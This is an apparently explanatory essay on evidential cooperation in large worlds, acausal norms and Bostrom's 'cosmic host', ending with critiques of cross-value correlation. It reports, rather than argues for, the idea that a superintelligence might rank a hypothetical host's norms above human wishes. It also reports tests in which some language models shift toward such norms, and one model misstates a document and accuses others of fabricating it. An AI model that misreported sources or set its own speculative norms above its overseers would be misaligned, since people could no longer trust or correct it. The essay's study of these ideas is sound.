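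To put this generally, let there be *n* parties with one unit of resources each. A unit spent on a private good is worth 1 to its owner, and a unit spent on the shared good is worth *v* to everybody. A party that switches to the shared good alone gives up 1 and gains only *v*. If they all switch, each gives up 1 and gets *v* from every party, including itself. So the shared good is better for all of them when

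*n* × *v* > 1

With a million people and *v* at one thousandth, each ends up with 1,000 instead of 1.

Trading private goods yields much smaller gains than producing shared ones, as long as everyone is equally good at producing everything. If two people each own a galaxy and find a way to give each of them 99.999 per cent of what they could want from the two galaxies, each is only about twice as well off as before. A hundredfold gain would require an outcome close to ideal by the standards of a hundred different value systems at once. The gains from a shared good don't depend on such a coincidence, and they grow with each additional party that values it.

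The change can be abrupt. In another of Forethought's examples, people have $100 trillion to spend on everyday comforts, private projects and a shared good. They soon have enough comforts, and they value a dollar spent on private projects five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

| | Comforts | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One person owns everything** | $400 | almost $100 trillion | nothing |
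| **Ten billion equal owners, acting separately** | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing |
| **Ten billion equal owners, acting together** | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |

Here *nv* is 2. With fewer than five billion owners, *nv* would be below 1, and the owners would give nothing to the shared good even if they acted together.

A norm can also be a moral public good. If every civilisation asked for consent before crossing boundaries, each would lose some opportunities but might value a universe where all the others asked too. This applies only to civilisations that care how strangers treat one another in places they will never see.

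### Shared goods without a government

Governments on Earth pay for most public goods through taxes, but distant civilisations have no common government. According to Forethought, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) could take the place of one, since anyone who decides to keep their own money should expect similar agents to keep theirs. Even a dictator who owned the whole Earth, with nobody there to make a deal with, would have this reason to pay.

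As in the exchange of forests for concerts, the correlation can be weak. Suppose that your paying makes each of the other *n* − 1 parties only one percentage point more likely to pay. The shared good then brings you

*v* × (1 + 0.01 × (*n* − 1))

for each unit you give up. With a million parties and *v* at one thousandth, this comes to about 10, so paying is still clearly worthwhile for a follower of EDT. For a follower of CDT the same unit brings only *v*, or a thousandth.

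The calculation changes if some of the correlated agents also share your private aims. Let *s* be the number who do, counting you. If you care only about your own consumption, no other agent shares your private aim and *s* is 1. Suppose for simplicity that everyone's choice matches yours. If you choose the private good, you get *s*, because you value what these agents produce. The shared good is then better only when *nv* is greater than *s*. In the example *nv* is 1,000, so a hundred such agents make little difference, but 5,000 would make the private good the better choice. The choice therefore depends on the ratio of correlated agents who share your wider values to those who also share your private ones. Forethought's three authors disagree about how large this ratio is, because they disagree about how closely an agent's private values correlate with its way of making decisions.

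The argument also requires people to spend more on things that become cheaper. Today, even people who learn that some charity does enormous good per dollar rarely move money to it from their own comforts. Forethought notes that someone who always spends a fixed share of income on shared goods would not change that share, however many others matched it. The argument also requires people's values to overlap only in part, since identical values would leave nothing to coordinate and values with nothing in common would leave no shared good.

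Parties do not always choose to promote the most widely shared good. Forethought describes a nationalist who values a benefit to the nation 100 times as much as a benefit to everyone, and so would rather join one billion fellow nationalists than ten billion people in general, because 100 times one billion is more than ten billion. Civilisations could likewise form many blocs around narrower aims, because parties look for the largest *nv*, not the largest *n*. They could also agree on something bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. Including aliens might favour broader aims, or it might favour whatever civilisations capable of ECL find useful, such as growth.

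### Why not merge?

Wei Dai asked Critch why civilisations would end up with norms at all. Each could work out its ultimate values, express them as a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a score) and merge it with everyone else's. They would all then pursue the merged function, much as in Oesterheld's compromise. Dai said only that it was unclear how to tell whether this would happen.

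Critch replied that merging leaves you vulnerable, so you need rules about whether, how and how far to do it. One question is how to combine the parties' gains. Suppose one plan gives two parties gains of 10 and 0, and another gives them 4 each. They would choose the first plan if they added the gains (10 against 8), but the second if they multiplied them (16 against 0). Critch takes from the mathematician Scott Garrabrant the idea that multiplying is more like keeping a boundary between the parties, since nobody's loss disappears into the total. A party might also try to dominate the merger by rewriting its own preferences beforehand to be enormously strong. Civilisations would also have to check that no group of them could do better by merging among themselves and opposing the rest.

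This is a good reason to think that some rules have to come before a merger. It doesn't show that those rules would resemble human rules about consent, or that they would matter much once everyone was pursuing the same utility function. Dai also pointed out that if civilisations often lose control to AIs they built by accident, most of the parties may be such AIs, which makes their agreements even harder to guess.

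### Norms we have never thought of

A review of *Acausal normalcy* on LessWrong accepted that agents would mostly reason about one another instead of running simulations, and that it helps to think about the whole population at once. But the reviewer doubted that proofs are the right model, because searching for them takes too much computation and nobody knows how to extend the results far beyond programs like FairBot playing the prisoner's dilemma. The reviewer still expected someone to find another mathematical justification for superrationality.

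The reviewer also found it plausible but far from clear that boundaries would be central, because Critch had produced little mathematics to support the idea. Human moral philosophy reflects human biases and life on Earth, while widespread norms might depend on facts about the universe that we don't know. For example, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for a reason we haven't thought of, and we would be breaking a norm against them without knowing it. Critch's hope that the norms are easy to discover gives some reassurance, but only if the civilisations that set them care whether latecomers can learn them.

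It is also unclear whom the norms would protect. The usual reason for being nice to others is that they will then be nice to you, but this matters less to agents who have little to fear. The reviewer suggested that humans might not be advanced enough to count, or that our treatment of animals might already have marked us as defectors. When a commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* proposed that most civilisations would approve of exploiting beings with no power, Critch disagreed, though less confidently than about stealing. He thinks conscious beings would want a kind of insurance in case they became powerless themselves. A civilisation sure of staying powerful would have little reason to want this insurance.

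## Bostrom's cosmic host and its norms

If other civilisations already follow common norms, we are newcomers who had no part in making them. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers how such newcomers should behave, and in particular what kind of AI they should build.

Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, counting any other universes. Its members might be civilisations as large as galaxies, superintelligences (AIs far more capable than humans in almost every field), beings who run a simulation we live in, or gods. Critch looks for norms that anyone could work out by reasoning, whereas Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on how the host's norms arose. He thinks they could matter to us even before we know what they are. His paper is a draft in outline form, and he presents many of its claims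 only as possibilities.

### Why a host probably exists

Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because there are several different ways for one to exist. One is that we live in a simulation, and his well-known simulation argument gives some reason to take this seriously. Suppose that one civilisation in a thousand survives long enough to simulate whole histories like ours, with conscious people in them, and that each one that does so runs a million simulations. There are then a thousand simulated histories for every original one. If the people in them can't tell the difference, someone with our evidence should think they are almost certainly in a simulation. In general, if a fraction *p* of civilisations run *N* simulations each, the simulated share of all such histories is

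*pN* / (*pN* + 1)

This is close to 1 unless *pN* is small. For *pN* to be small, nearly all civilisations must die out before they can run such simulations, or nearly all those that can must choose not to. The argument doesn't establish which of the three possibilities is true, but if we are in a simulation, at least one simulator exists. Bostrom used to put the probability that we are in one at 20 to 30 per cent, though he now avoids giving a figure.

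A host might also exist simply because the universe, or a multiverse, is big enough to contain advanced civilisations somewhere. Bostrom's argument doesn't require aliens in the part of the universe we can observe, where there may well be none.

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics can make it more likely that we are in a simulation. Suppose a quantum coin toss decides whether a simulator arises, and a simulator would run a million copies of our history. If there is only one world, we are about 50 per cent likely to be in a simulation. If there are many, both results occur, each in a branch with half the total weight. The simulated histories then have a combined weight of 500,000 and the original ones a combined weight of 1, so we are almost certainly in a simulation. But the expected number of simulated histories is the same either way, so someone who cares impartially about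 everyone in them may have no reason to act differently.

(The one-world figure assumes that your existence is not in itself evidence that there are many observers. Some philosophers think it is. On their view, known as the self-indication assumption, large populations and therefore hosts are more likely from the start.)

Gods would meet the definition too. *God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024), a theological reply to Bostrom, calls the host God and regards God as natural, though miraculously powerful by human standards. We might also create a host by building superintelligence.

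Together these possibilities make it fairly likely that something fits the definition, but they don't support any particular claim about what it wants. A simulator could switch us off tomorrow, a civilisation beyond our horizon can do nothing to us, and a superintelligence that we have yet to build has no norms for us to break. If an argument depends on one kind of host, only the probability of that kind counts towards it.

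### Influence beyond the host's reach

If intelligent life is rare, every member of the host may be unable to reach our part of the universe. A simulator could intervene here but might choose not to, perhaps because doing so would spoil the simulation. Bostrom compares this restraint to that of parents who want their child to take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that guarantees it, but they think this would be disrespectful, so they hope the child will choose the farm freely.

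A member of the host might care about us for our own sake or because of a third party. Suppose the music-lovers predict how we behave, and protect more forests if they expect us to treat animals well. Other forest-lovers, far from both us and the music-lovers, then have a reason to want us to treat animals well, even if they care nothing for animals. Bostrom thinks connections like this could help a host with many different aims to act together.

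The host could influence us by basing what it does in its own regions on its predictions of what we do in ours. If we care about those regions and take this into account, its preferences affect our choices. This is acausal trade with a much stronger partner, and an agent that follows CDT would reject it for the usual reasons.

Other routes are causal. We might one day meet a more advanced civilisation, or build a superintelligence that joins the host and then has power over us. A simulator that has refrained from intervening might start. On some religious views, God shapes the fate of souls more directly after death. A causal decision theorist can take all of these possibilities seriously, so Bostrom's case for respecting the host doesn't depend entirely on EDT. The case is weaker without EDT, though, because it then covers only hosts that might someday causally affect us.

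### How the host might come to agree

The members of a host might be in open conflict, indifferent to one another, or fully united. Bostrom describes several ways they could come to share norms.

The values of different civilisations might converge as they develop. Perhaps sufficiently enlightened beings all come to want the same things, or societies that have AI advisers and can redesign themselves end up with one of a few stable arrangements. Human societies haven't converged very far, but Bostrom considers this weak evidence against convergence because technology has yet to transform the conditions they live in. Even civilisations that lose control of their AIs might nearly always lose it to AIs with the same goal.

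Convergence on the same values produces harmony among superintelligences only if those values don't refer to whoever holds them. If every superintelligence wants high reward for *itself*, they all want the same thing in one sense, but none of them benefits when another one with that goal appears.

Members of the cosmic host that meet could develop norms through dealings with one another, as people do, while those that never meet could model one another's choices and base their own on what they expect. In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom (2022) adds the simpler possibility that civilisations might just dislike the thought of others' disapproval. This would work across any distance, because a civilisation can disapprove of a type of act without knowing who commits it.

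Agents can agree on one norm without agreeing on everything. For example, two countries at war may both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

### Why we might respect its norms

The prudential reason is that what happens to us, or to things we care about, may depend on whether we comply. This can be true even if the beings who set the norms can't affect us directly. In Bostrom's example, a worker deals only with a junior manager, who answers to a senior one. The worker still benefits from learning what the senior manager wants, because this affects how the junior manager will react.

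Bostrom also gives three possible moral grounds. One, which he calls constitutive, is that cosmic norms might be part of what morality *is*. This draws on the theory in "Base Camp for Mt. Ethics" that a society's moral norms are a slightly idealised version of how its members actually praise and blame one another. The idealisation corrects factual mistakes, so if people condemn someone for poisoning a well that nobody poisoned, their anger doesn't show that the person broke a norm. The idealisation has to be slight because people gain little from knowing that their accusers would change their minds after a million years of reflection.

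Communities with their own norms can sit inside larger ones, as a profession does inside a country. Bostrom conjectures that the cosmic host's norms are at the top of this hierarchy, and calls them "higher morality". They might be much more idealised than ours, since a host with superintelligence could work out where long reflection leads, and may already have changed its behaviour to match.

The derivative ground is that ordinary morality might tell us to respect cosmic norms even if those norms aren't part of morality. If everyone else in your sleeping compartment on a train wants the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to get your way. A guest should follow house rules that seem misguided. A new immigrant may have a duty to obey a mildly harmful law, even when nobody would notice a violation. These cases are persuasive, but the people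 in them can find out what the rules are. The guest and the immigrant also chose to enter somebody else's territory, whereas we evolved here.

The epistemic ground applies if moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants or agrees to. The members of the host know far more than we do about almost everything else, so they are probably better judges of morality too. Since they haven't told us their opinions, we can only guess at them by thinking about morality ourselves. Bostrom suggests it still helps to imagine how a dispute would look to a neutral observer or to beings with a different evolutionary history. We could also save resources until we know more.

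But we can't leave everything to wiser descendants, because they might know the norms and not care about them. Some selfish reasons for behaving well, such as Critch's insurance against becoming powerless, would also disappear once our descendants knew they were safe.

The constitutive ground holds only if moral truth depends on the norms that communities have, while the epistemic ground holds only if moral truth is independent of them. Someone unsure which is right can give each some weight, but can't give both full weight.

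### A good cosmic citizen

Bostrom guesses that the norms include avoiding harm to things here that the host probably cares about, supporting cooperation that benefits all sides, and eventually placing some of the resources we control under cosmic norms. He also thinks we should be modest and willing to learn. He suggests that saving a bumble bee that has strayed into your house is a small way to cooperate with the "great unknown", and that you can do it without calculating how many bees you could save if you devoted your life to them.

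These guesses would suit many kinds of host. They are also what a kind and sensible person might recommend with no host in mind, so it is hard to tell how much the idea of a host adds.

In the 2024 paper, Bostrom argues that we should build any superintelligence to be a good cosmic citizen, much as parents raise a child to be a good member of society. It would respect the host's norms and cooperate widely. It might keep some resources for its own purposes and have some say in what the norms should be, but neither it nor we would decide how much. The host might give one vote to each person, to each civilisation or to each unit of energy, or it might give extra votes to those who arrived first. Bostrom thinks it would be wrong to pick whichever system seems fairest to us and insist on it.

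He adds that the host might judge how we reach our decisions as well as what we decide, and that "game theory may be morally suspect". If so, most of the reasoning people use to work out what distant agents want could count against us.

### Why the host might dislike delay

At present the host has little influence here, because we don't know its norms and can't do much beyond the surface of one planet. A superintelligence could work out the norms and act on them across a much larger region. If it also shared the host's aims, the host would have little to lose from its existence, since it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred this. One that was cooperative but didn't share those aims could still be a useful trading partner, while a quarrelsome one might be worse for the host than having no superintelligence here.

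Bostrom then asks whether the host would care *when* we build it. He considers three effects of waiting.

The passage of time alone probably matters little to the cosmic host, since a century is very short on an astronomical scale. But it could matter if the host cares about beings alive today, because about 60 million people die each year.

Waiting also affects whether we ever build superintelligence. Natural disasters are very unlikely to end civilisation within a few centuries, but new weapons might end it much sooner. Civilisation might also stagnate permanently, for example if a regime used AI to detect and suppress all dissent. Bostrom therefore thinks that most delays make it more likely that we never build superintelligence, though racing could have the same effect if it led to a devastating war.

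Bostrom thinks a pause in AI development is much more likely to become permanent if world leaders impose it than if a leading developer chooses it. A developer with a year's lead that pauses for six months to check its safety measures will probably resume on schedule, because competitors are catching up. If campaigners persuade world leaders to ban all advanced AI for six months, public opinion may harden during the ban, and the agencies that enforce it may grow and want to extend it.

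Finally, waiting might change what the superintelligence is like, but Bostrom can't tell whether the host would welcome the change. More time might help us solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals we intend. But with an earlier start, a new AI might have less spare computing power to use, so its abilities might grow less explosively.

It is also unclear whether the host would want an AI aligned with us. It might, because human desires are fairly easy to satisfy. Most of us would prefer the certain use of one galaxy to a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. An AI whose goal required more resources might compete with the host for all of them. But if most of the host's members are the result of failed alignment, and such failures usually produce the same goal, they might prefer that we fail too, since our AI would then probably share their goal.

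Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, the host probably disfavours delays that significantly raise the chance that we never build superintelligence. If a delay doesn't do this, the host may prefer that we solve alignment first, provided the result is friendly enough to the host.

A simple model shows what this conclusion requires. Let *P* be the probability that we ever build superintelligence and *q* the probability that it is friendly to the host if we do. Suppose that a friendly one is worth 1 to the host, having none is worth 0, and a hostile one is worth −*h*. The expected value to the host is then

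*P* × (*q* − (1 − *q*) × *h*)

Suppose that a delay would lower *P* from 90 to 80 per cent and raise *q* from 60 to 65 per cent.

| | Without delay | With delay |
|---|---|---|
| **A hostile AI is merely useless (*h* = 0)** | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| **A hostile AI does as much harm as a friendly one does good (*h* = 1)** | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The host opposes the delay in the first case and favours it in the second. So even if the host cares about our region and the delay lowers *P*, the conclusion follows only if superintelligence is, on average, better for the host than none, and the delay does not improve the AI's character enough to compensate. Bostrom argues for the effect on *P* but leaves the effect on *q* open. Anyone who thinks that extra time would make AI considerably safer, and that a hostile AI would threaten its neighbours, can accept everything else he says about the host and still favour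 a long delay.

Even if the host wanted us to hurry, we would have to weigh this against the interests of people on Earth. Bostrom says the paper doesn't try to cover every consideration.

### A ladder of assumptions

The argument needs six assumptions, each of which depends on the ones before it. Rationality comes first, as step 0, because without it we couldn't reason about distant civilisations.

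0. **Rationality.** Some idea of rationality that we understand also applies to superintelligences and aliens.
1. **Existence.** Other advanced civilisations, or agents like them, exist.
2. **Coordination.** At least some of them can coordinate on a large scale, perhaps acausally.
3. **Preferences.** They have stable preferences about the cosmos at large.
4. **Normativity.** Some of these preferences are morally binding on us, or we would be prudent to follow them.
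5. **Discoverability.** A superintelligence could find out what they are.

If each step had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true would be 26 per cent. Bostrom thinks that even a small chance that cosmic cooperation works is worth some investment. That is a reasonable case for modest gestures, but a much weaker one for letting the host's supposed wishes decide when to build superintelligence, where a mistake could do great harm.

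Large-universe arguments support step 1 but give little support to step 0. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that evolution does not tend to produce human-like intelligence. Octopuses have dexterous arms and behave intelligently, but they haven't developed technology. An alien civilisation might thrive by following simple habits that suit its surroundings, and never consider what its decisions indicate about anyone else's.

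Another reason to doubt Step 5 is that it may be impossible to learn by thought alone whether a host exists. A superintelligence might be excellent at working out what a host *would* want if there were one, but still need evidence that there is one, such as a signal from aliens or a sign that our world is a simulation.

### Civilisations that keep to themselves

Step 3 fails for any civilisation that doesn't care what others do, and an advanced civilisation might not care for many reasons. Some might stop growing when they reach the limits of their energy supply, or of their ability to govern across light years. The novelist Stanisław Lem imagined civilisations that merge into their environment until they are indistinguishable from it. Others might be indifferent to strangers, or think it wrong to interfere with them. Others might hide, on the "dark forest" theory that civilisations which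 meet tend to fight.

The futurist John Smart proposes that advanced civilisations retreat into smaller and denser forms of computing. He thinks they avoid contacting younger civilisations because a message would make everyone develop in the same way and destroy a valuable diversity. If Smart is right, a host might care about us a great deal and still want no influence over us. Another hypothesis is that civilisations sleep for billions of years until the universe is cooler and computing is more efficient. They would act only to stop others from taking their resources while they slept, and might wake up disagreeing with whatever the others had settled. The astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests that intelligence could wither once a civilisation is so well adapted that nothing surprises it.

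The usual reply is that one expansionist civilisation, or one breakaway group from a quiet civilisation, is enough to fill a large region. Those that spread will therefore control most of the territory, whatever the majority prefers. This is a good reason to expect expansion but not shared norms, since a civilisation might expand only to keep resources from its rivals.

There might also be no host yet. If we are among the first, nobody has agreed on anything, and whatever rules we spread could be the start of later cosmic norms. Humility towards a host would then give us no guidance, though we would still have reason to avoid permanent mistakes.

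### When a norm is only the will of the stronger

Bostrom defines the host as having preferences that *dominate*, which leaves open whether its rules are norms. A norm, in the usual sense, lasts because many parties expect one another to keep it. A rule that holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it is a form of domination. This difference affects our reasons for complying, because we might obey a tyrant out of prudence, but the case of the considerate train passenger would no longer apply.

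The host's rules are more or less like norms depending on how they arise. When civilisations of similar strength meet, they can negotiate much as countries do, although messages may take thousands of years and neither can check what happens deep inside the other's territory. If one is far stronger, it can give orders instead of negotiating.

A civilisation might also try to influence regions it doesn't govern, as great powers on Earth have often done because it takes fewer resources than conquest. Negotiating across cosmic distances is slow, so the parties would probably have to fix their policies in advance. An offer would be hard to tell from an order, especially if the weaker party had no say in the terms.

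Civilisations that coordinate only through correlated decisions or mutual prediction can't use physical force on one another. Their norms are therefore less open to this objection and have the best claim to our respect, although a civilisation with more to offer could still demand better terms. But we also have the least reason to think these norms exist, because they require civilisations to reason in compatible ways.

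Bostrom raises a similar worry about his own theory, which treats morality as a tidied-up version of norms. If the powerful have the most influence over those norms, the weak might have no protection. He replies that norms protecting the weak can still arise, for instance when one faction of an elite seeks popular support against another. Influential altruists can also use their power on behalf of the weak. He hopes for a "cosmic welfare norm" that would give newcomers like us a small say in the rules.

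He also suggests that "might makes right" might not have been true even if we had adopted it as our norm. People in that world might be using the word "right" for something else, just as they might use "water" for a different liquid. This is a good reply, but it also applies to the host. If a host had cruel norms, we could say that those norms aren't about what *we* mean by "right", and that we have no moral reason to follow them. Someone who accepts this can't also assume that whatever the host agrees on is part of morality.

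### Tests on language models

If a superintelligence is supposed to discover and follow cosmic norms, it is natural to ask how today's AI systems respond to the idea. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, published online in March 2026, describes tests on language models from several developers. ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence.)

The researcher started with 37 principles modelled on an early set that the AI company Anthropic published for its Claude models. Six simulated delegates with different ethical views, including a Kantian, a Buddhist and an advocate of cosmic cooperation, proposed changes to every principle. A language model then combined the proposals into a "constitution" for a superintelligence. One version put the probability that a host and its norms exist at 10 per cent, and another at 90 per cent.

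The tested models read one of these constitutions, or none, and then responded to 30 scenarios that other language models had written using science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each scenario, they chose whether to put human welfare, the reduction of suffering or cosmic norms first. Most tests were run three times.

Without a constitution, the models rarely put cosmic norms first. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so 18 per cent of the time, compared with 3 to 7 per cent for two versions of Claude Opus and 0 to 11 per cent for two of OpenAI's GPT models. Claude usually favoured human welfare, and GPT favoured reducing suffering. With the 90 per cent constitution, Gemini 3 Pro's figure rose to 35 per cent, and with the 10 per cent one it fell by 15 points. Claude Opus 4.6 rose by only 3 points, or about one scenario in thirty. Claude Opus 4.5 favoured human welfare 18 points less often,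 but most of that shift went to reducing suffering and only 4 points to cosmic norms.

The researcher wrote another constitution without any cosmic content to test whether the models were responding to the reasoning or only to the mention of aliens. Its instruction was to choose policies that would be good for all similar agents to follow, an approach similar to updateless decision theory. The table shows the percentage-point increase in how often each model put cosmic norms first.

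| | 90 per cent constitution | Decision theory only |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 17 | 25 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 12 | 26 |
| **OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct** | 7 | 20 |

So the models didn't need to read about aliens to favour cosmic norms. But the shorter constitution also left out a rule that gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering, which could explain some of the difference. In one scenario, cosmic coordination depended on an engine in which trillions of simulated beings suffered. Several models chose the cosmic option with no constitution, but switched to preventing suffering when given the 90 per cent constitution, and cited this rule. A model that seems to resist cosmic norms may just be following another part of its instructions.

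The researcher also gave the models an existing set of questions about problems like Newcomb's. The 90 per cent constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro's answers 29 points towards EDT, compared with 12 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 for GPT-5.1. OLMo Instruct had become more favourable to cosmic norms but moved towards CDT, so it may not have followed the reasoning behind those norms.

The models were better at criticising the host than at defending it. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debated the idea, the copy instructed to be slightly more sympathetic gave in after about 24 turns. In both runs of a discussion between three models, Gemini 3 Pro insisted that the 10 per cent constitution expressed about 90 per cent confidence, even when the others quoted the text. In one run, it accused them of making up a more comfortable document.

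The exact figures don't mean much, because there were so few runs and language models wrote both the scenarios and the constitutions. As a useful check, *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* proposes giving Gemini a constitution of the same length and layout, but with subtle flaws that make its reasoning incoherent. If Gemini's answers shifted just as much, decision theory would not explain the shift.

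## Whether our choices are correlated with those of agents with other values

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) requires our choices to be evidence about the choices of agents who want different things than we do. It benefits us only if enough of those agents decide the way we do.

Take the earlier exchange of 10 forests for 25, with equal numbers of forest-lovers and music-lovers. Let *r* be our influence over the average music-lover, divided by our influence over the average forest-lover. For every 10 forests we lose because like-minded civilisations switch, we gain 25*r* forests.

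| Relative influence (*r*) | Forests lost | Forests gained | Gain needed per forest given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 10 | 25 | 1 |
| **40%** | 10 | 10 | 2.5 |
| **10%** | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |
| **1%** | 10 | 0.25 | 100 |

At 10 per cent, we lose 10 forests to gain 2.5. So the dispute is about how strong the correlation is between agents with different values, and whether the available deals are good enough to make up for its weakness.

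### Common origins

In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), Jim Buhler accepts that ECL is rational in theory but argues that it gives people no practical reason to change which problems they work on.

Buhler argues that when two agents' decisions are correlated, that is evidence that they have similar values. Buhler's reasoning is that the most likely explanation for the correlation is a common origin, such as shared genes, experiences or mental architecture, and that a common origin that makes agents decide alike probably also gives them similar values.

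Buhler supports the first premise by pointing out that two animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related. Unrelated animals sometimes evolve the same design, but much less often. He also imagines Alice playing a prisoner's dilemma after lunch, either against herself before lunch or against a superrational agent from somewhere else in the multiverse. Most people would bet that the earlier Alice is more likely than the superrational agent to make the same choice as her.

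That seems right, but it only compares one agent with one other. As Finnveden notes, your choice is the best evidence about people in exactly your position, but weak evidence about a much larger number of agents can matter more in total. Suppose a million close relatives of our civilisation, all forest-lovers, are each 50 percentage points more likely to switch to music if we do. A billion strangers, half of them forest-lovers and half music-lovers, are each only 1 point more likely to switch. We lose 5 million forests through the relatives. Through the strangers, we lose 50 million from the forest-lovers and gain 125 million from the music-lovers. The relatives make little difference to the total, although each one resembles us far more than any stranger does.

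To defeat the argument for ECL, Buhler needs the strangers who decide as we do either to share our values or to have values we can't predict. His second premise doesn't show that they share our values, because it is about agents with a common origin, and these strangers have no common origin with us. He does argue that we can't predict their values. Only a few narrow paths would lead a stranger to decide as Alice does, and it would be surprising if agents with every kind of values were equally likely to follow them. Alice therefore can't assume that the strangers correlated with her are a fair sample of all superrational agents.

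### What has to match

An earlier essay by Buhler, *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), sets out what two players need for their decisions to be correlated, or "entangled" in his words. They must have compatible decision theories, have seen compatible evidence, and process information similarly enough to reach the same beliefs about whether their decisions are correlated. Even two followers of EDT might choose differently if they disagree about whether their choices are correlated.

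Buhler thinks people greatly underestimate how demanding these conditions are. Alice might respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood, or on the voice and status of the person presenting it. He says on an ambitious day he would look for reasons to think a stranger's choice is correlated with his, but on another day he would assume it isn't and defect.

This fragility weakens our correlation with everyone, including agents who share our values. If it weakens our correlation equally with agents who share our values and those who don't, the ratio *r* stays the same, and in a large universe the ratio is what matters. The fragility also makes the earlier Alice a less reliable guide to the later one, which reduces the advantage that close relatives were supposed to have. For simplicity, Buhler treats decisions as either correlated or not, but a change of mood that only sometimes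 alters a decision would leave some correlation.

A commenter objected that only the players' beliefs should matter. Two agents might reach the same beliefs by completely different routes and correctly believe that they share those beliefs and a decision rule. It seems they should then cooperate. Buhler replied that believing two choices are correlated doesn't make them so. Alice might cooperate with a program that always cooperates because she wrongly thinks it reasons as she does. She would have done better by defecting, since the program would have cooperated anyway. The commenter is describing what Alice should do given her beliefs, while Buhler is asking whether those beliefs are justified. Both matter, because Alice can choose rationally given her beliefs and still do worse if they are wrong.

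Alice will usually be unsure. An appendix, *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?*, weighs each outcome by how likely Bob is to cooperate given what Alice does. To see what this implies with Hofstadter's payoffs, let *e* be the probability that Bob's choice is sure to match Alice's. Otherwise, Bob cooperates with probability *q* whatever she does. Cooperating is worth 3*e* + 3*q*(1 − *e*), and defecting is worth *e* + (1 + 4*q*)(1 − *e*). Cooperating is better when

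2*e* > (1 + *q*)(1 − *e*)

If an uncorrelated Bob would never cooperate, *e* has to be above one third. If he would always cooperate, *e* has to be above one half, because Alice could then exploit him by defecting.

### Not knowing whom to help

Buhler mainly doubts that we could ever learn what agents whose choices are correlated with ours want. Alice would have to work out which histories produce agents who decide as she does, and what values those histories tend to produce. Buhler thinks this would require extremely detailed simulations, which would probably take more resources than the deal was worth. If Alice relied on a crude guess instead, she would be more likely to lose than gain. He therefore thinks we should act as if we had never heard of ECL until someone gives us a good reason to change.

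But not knowing *r* doesn't mean that it is small. If *r* is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 100 per cent, its average is 55 per cent, and we can expect to gain 13.75 forests for every 10 we lose. Carrying on as before is better only if the average is below 40 per cent. Not knowing what the strangers want is a bigger problem, because we wouldn't know to make music for them and might make something they hate.

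Buhler warns that the essay may not reflect his current views, and says that DiGiovanni makes the same case better in a critique written in 2023, which the Center on Long-Term Risk listed in December 2025. The critique sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values. On this view, ECL gives no useful guidance to humans or early AIs, and probably none to advanced superintelligences. When sharing the critique on LessWrong, DiGiovanni wrote that it "basically holds up" but mattered less than other topics.

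The claim about superintelligences depends on which problem is the serious one. A superintelligence might find out what strangers want, if our ignorance of that is the only problem. But if an agent's values shape how it makes decisions, greater intelligence won't create a correlation between agents with different values.

### Reasons to expect a correlation across values

Oesterheld would reply that agents can use the same decision procedure to pursue different goals. Finnveden adds that the argument for ECL is almost the same whatever you value, so if it persuades you, that is some evidence that it will persuade others, including those who want different things.

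Suppose you support faction A in a struggle for influence against faction B. You could put your effort into the struggle or into something both factions want, such as preventing a catastrophe. On a distant planet, a supporter of B faces the same choice against A. If you work for the common good, A loses a little influence here. But your choice is evidence that the distant supporter of B will also work for the common good, which would gain A a little influence there. Because the two situations are symmetric, it is hard to see why the difference in values should matter much.

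Some people who care about the very long-term future mainly want to create good lives, while others mainly want to prevent suffering. Finnveden reports that people in both groups have thought about ECL in similar ways. This is a problem for Buhler's second premise, because people with very similar backgrounds have ended up with different values while still reasoning alike. However, human values probably differ much less from one another than from alien values, so we can't tell from this example how far the correlation extends.

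Finnveden also gives a reason to expect weaker correlation with people who have different values. Most of your evidence about how people respond to ECL comes from seeing what other people do. Your own decision may add information mainly about people who are especially similar to you, and sharing your values may be part of that similarity. Finnveden's guess that *r* is at least 10 per cent for people with different values averages over this uncertainty.

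The case is weaker for distant misaligned AIs. Finnveden expects their minds and the decisions they face to be less similar to ours than those of evolved aliens. Even if ECL gave us some reason to help such AIs, Finnveden would be surprised if it meant we should value a random AI's goals more than half as much as our own. A distant AI that its makers had successfully aligned would share their values, so promoting those values would not require a separate deal with the AI.

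### A correlation depends on who is judging it

The question is difficult partly because no one can observe a correlation between two particular decisions. Suppose we and the music-lovers have complete descriptions of each other, but both civilisations are too complicated for either to predict the other's choice. We might notice that we share some feature, such as a way of settling disputes, and decide that we will probably choose alike. Our estimate of the correlation is a claim about our own uncertainty.

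We can test only some of our beliefs. If we forecast that the music-lovers will protect forests, what they do makes the forecast right or wrong, even if we never see it. But suppose we estimate how likely they would be to protect forests *if we made music*, and then we don't make any. What they do doesn't show whether that estimate was right.

A proof can settle whether Fermat's last theorem is true, but there is no obvious way to settle whether it would be true if the second decimal digit of pi were 9. That digit is 4, so the question assumes something impossible. A civilisation that knows exactly how its own program works but hasn't yet worked out what the program will choose faces similar questions. It has to reason about several possible choices, even though its program can produce only one of them.

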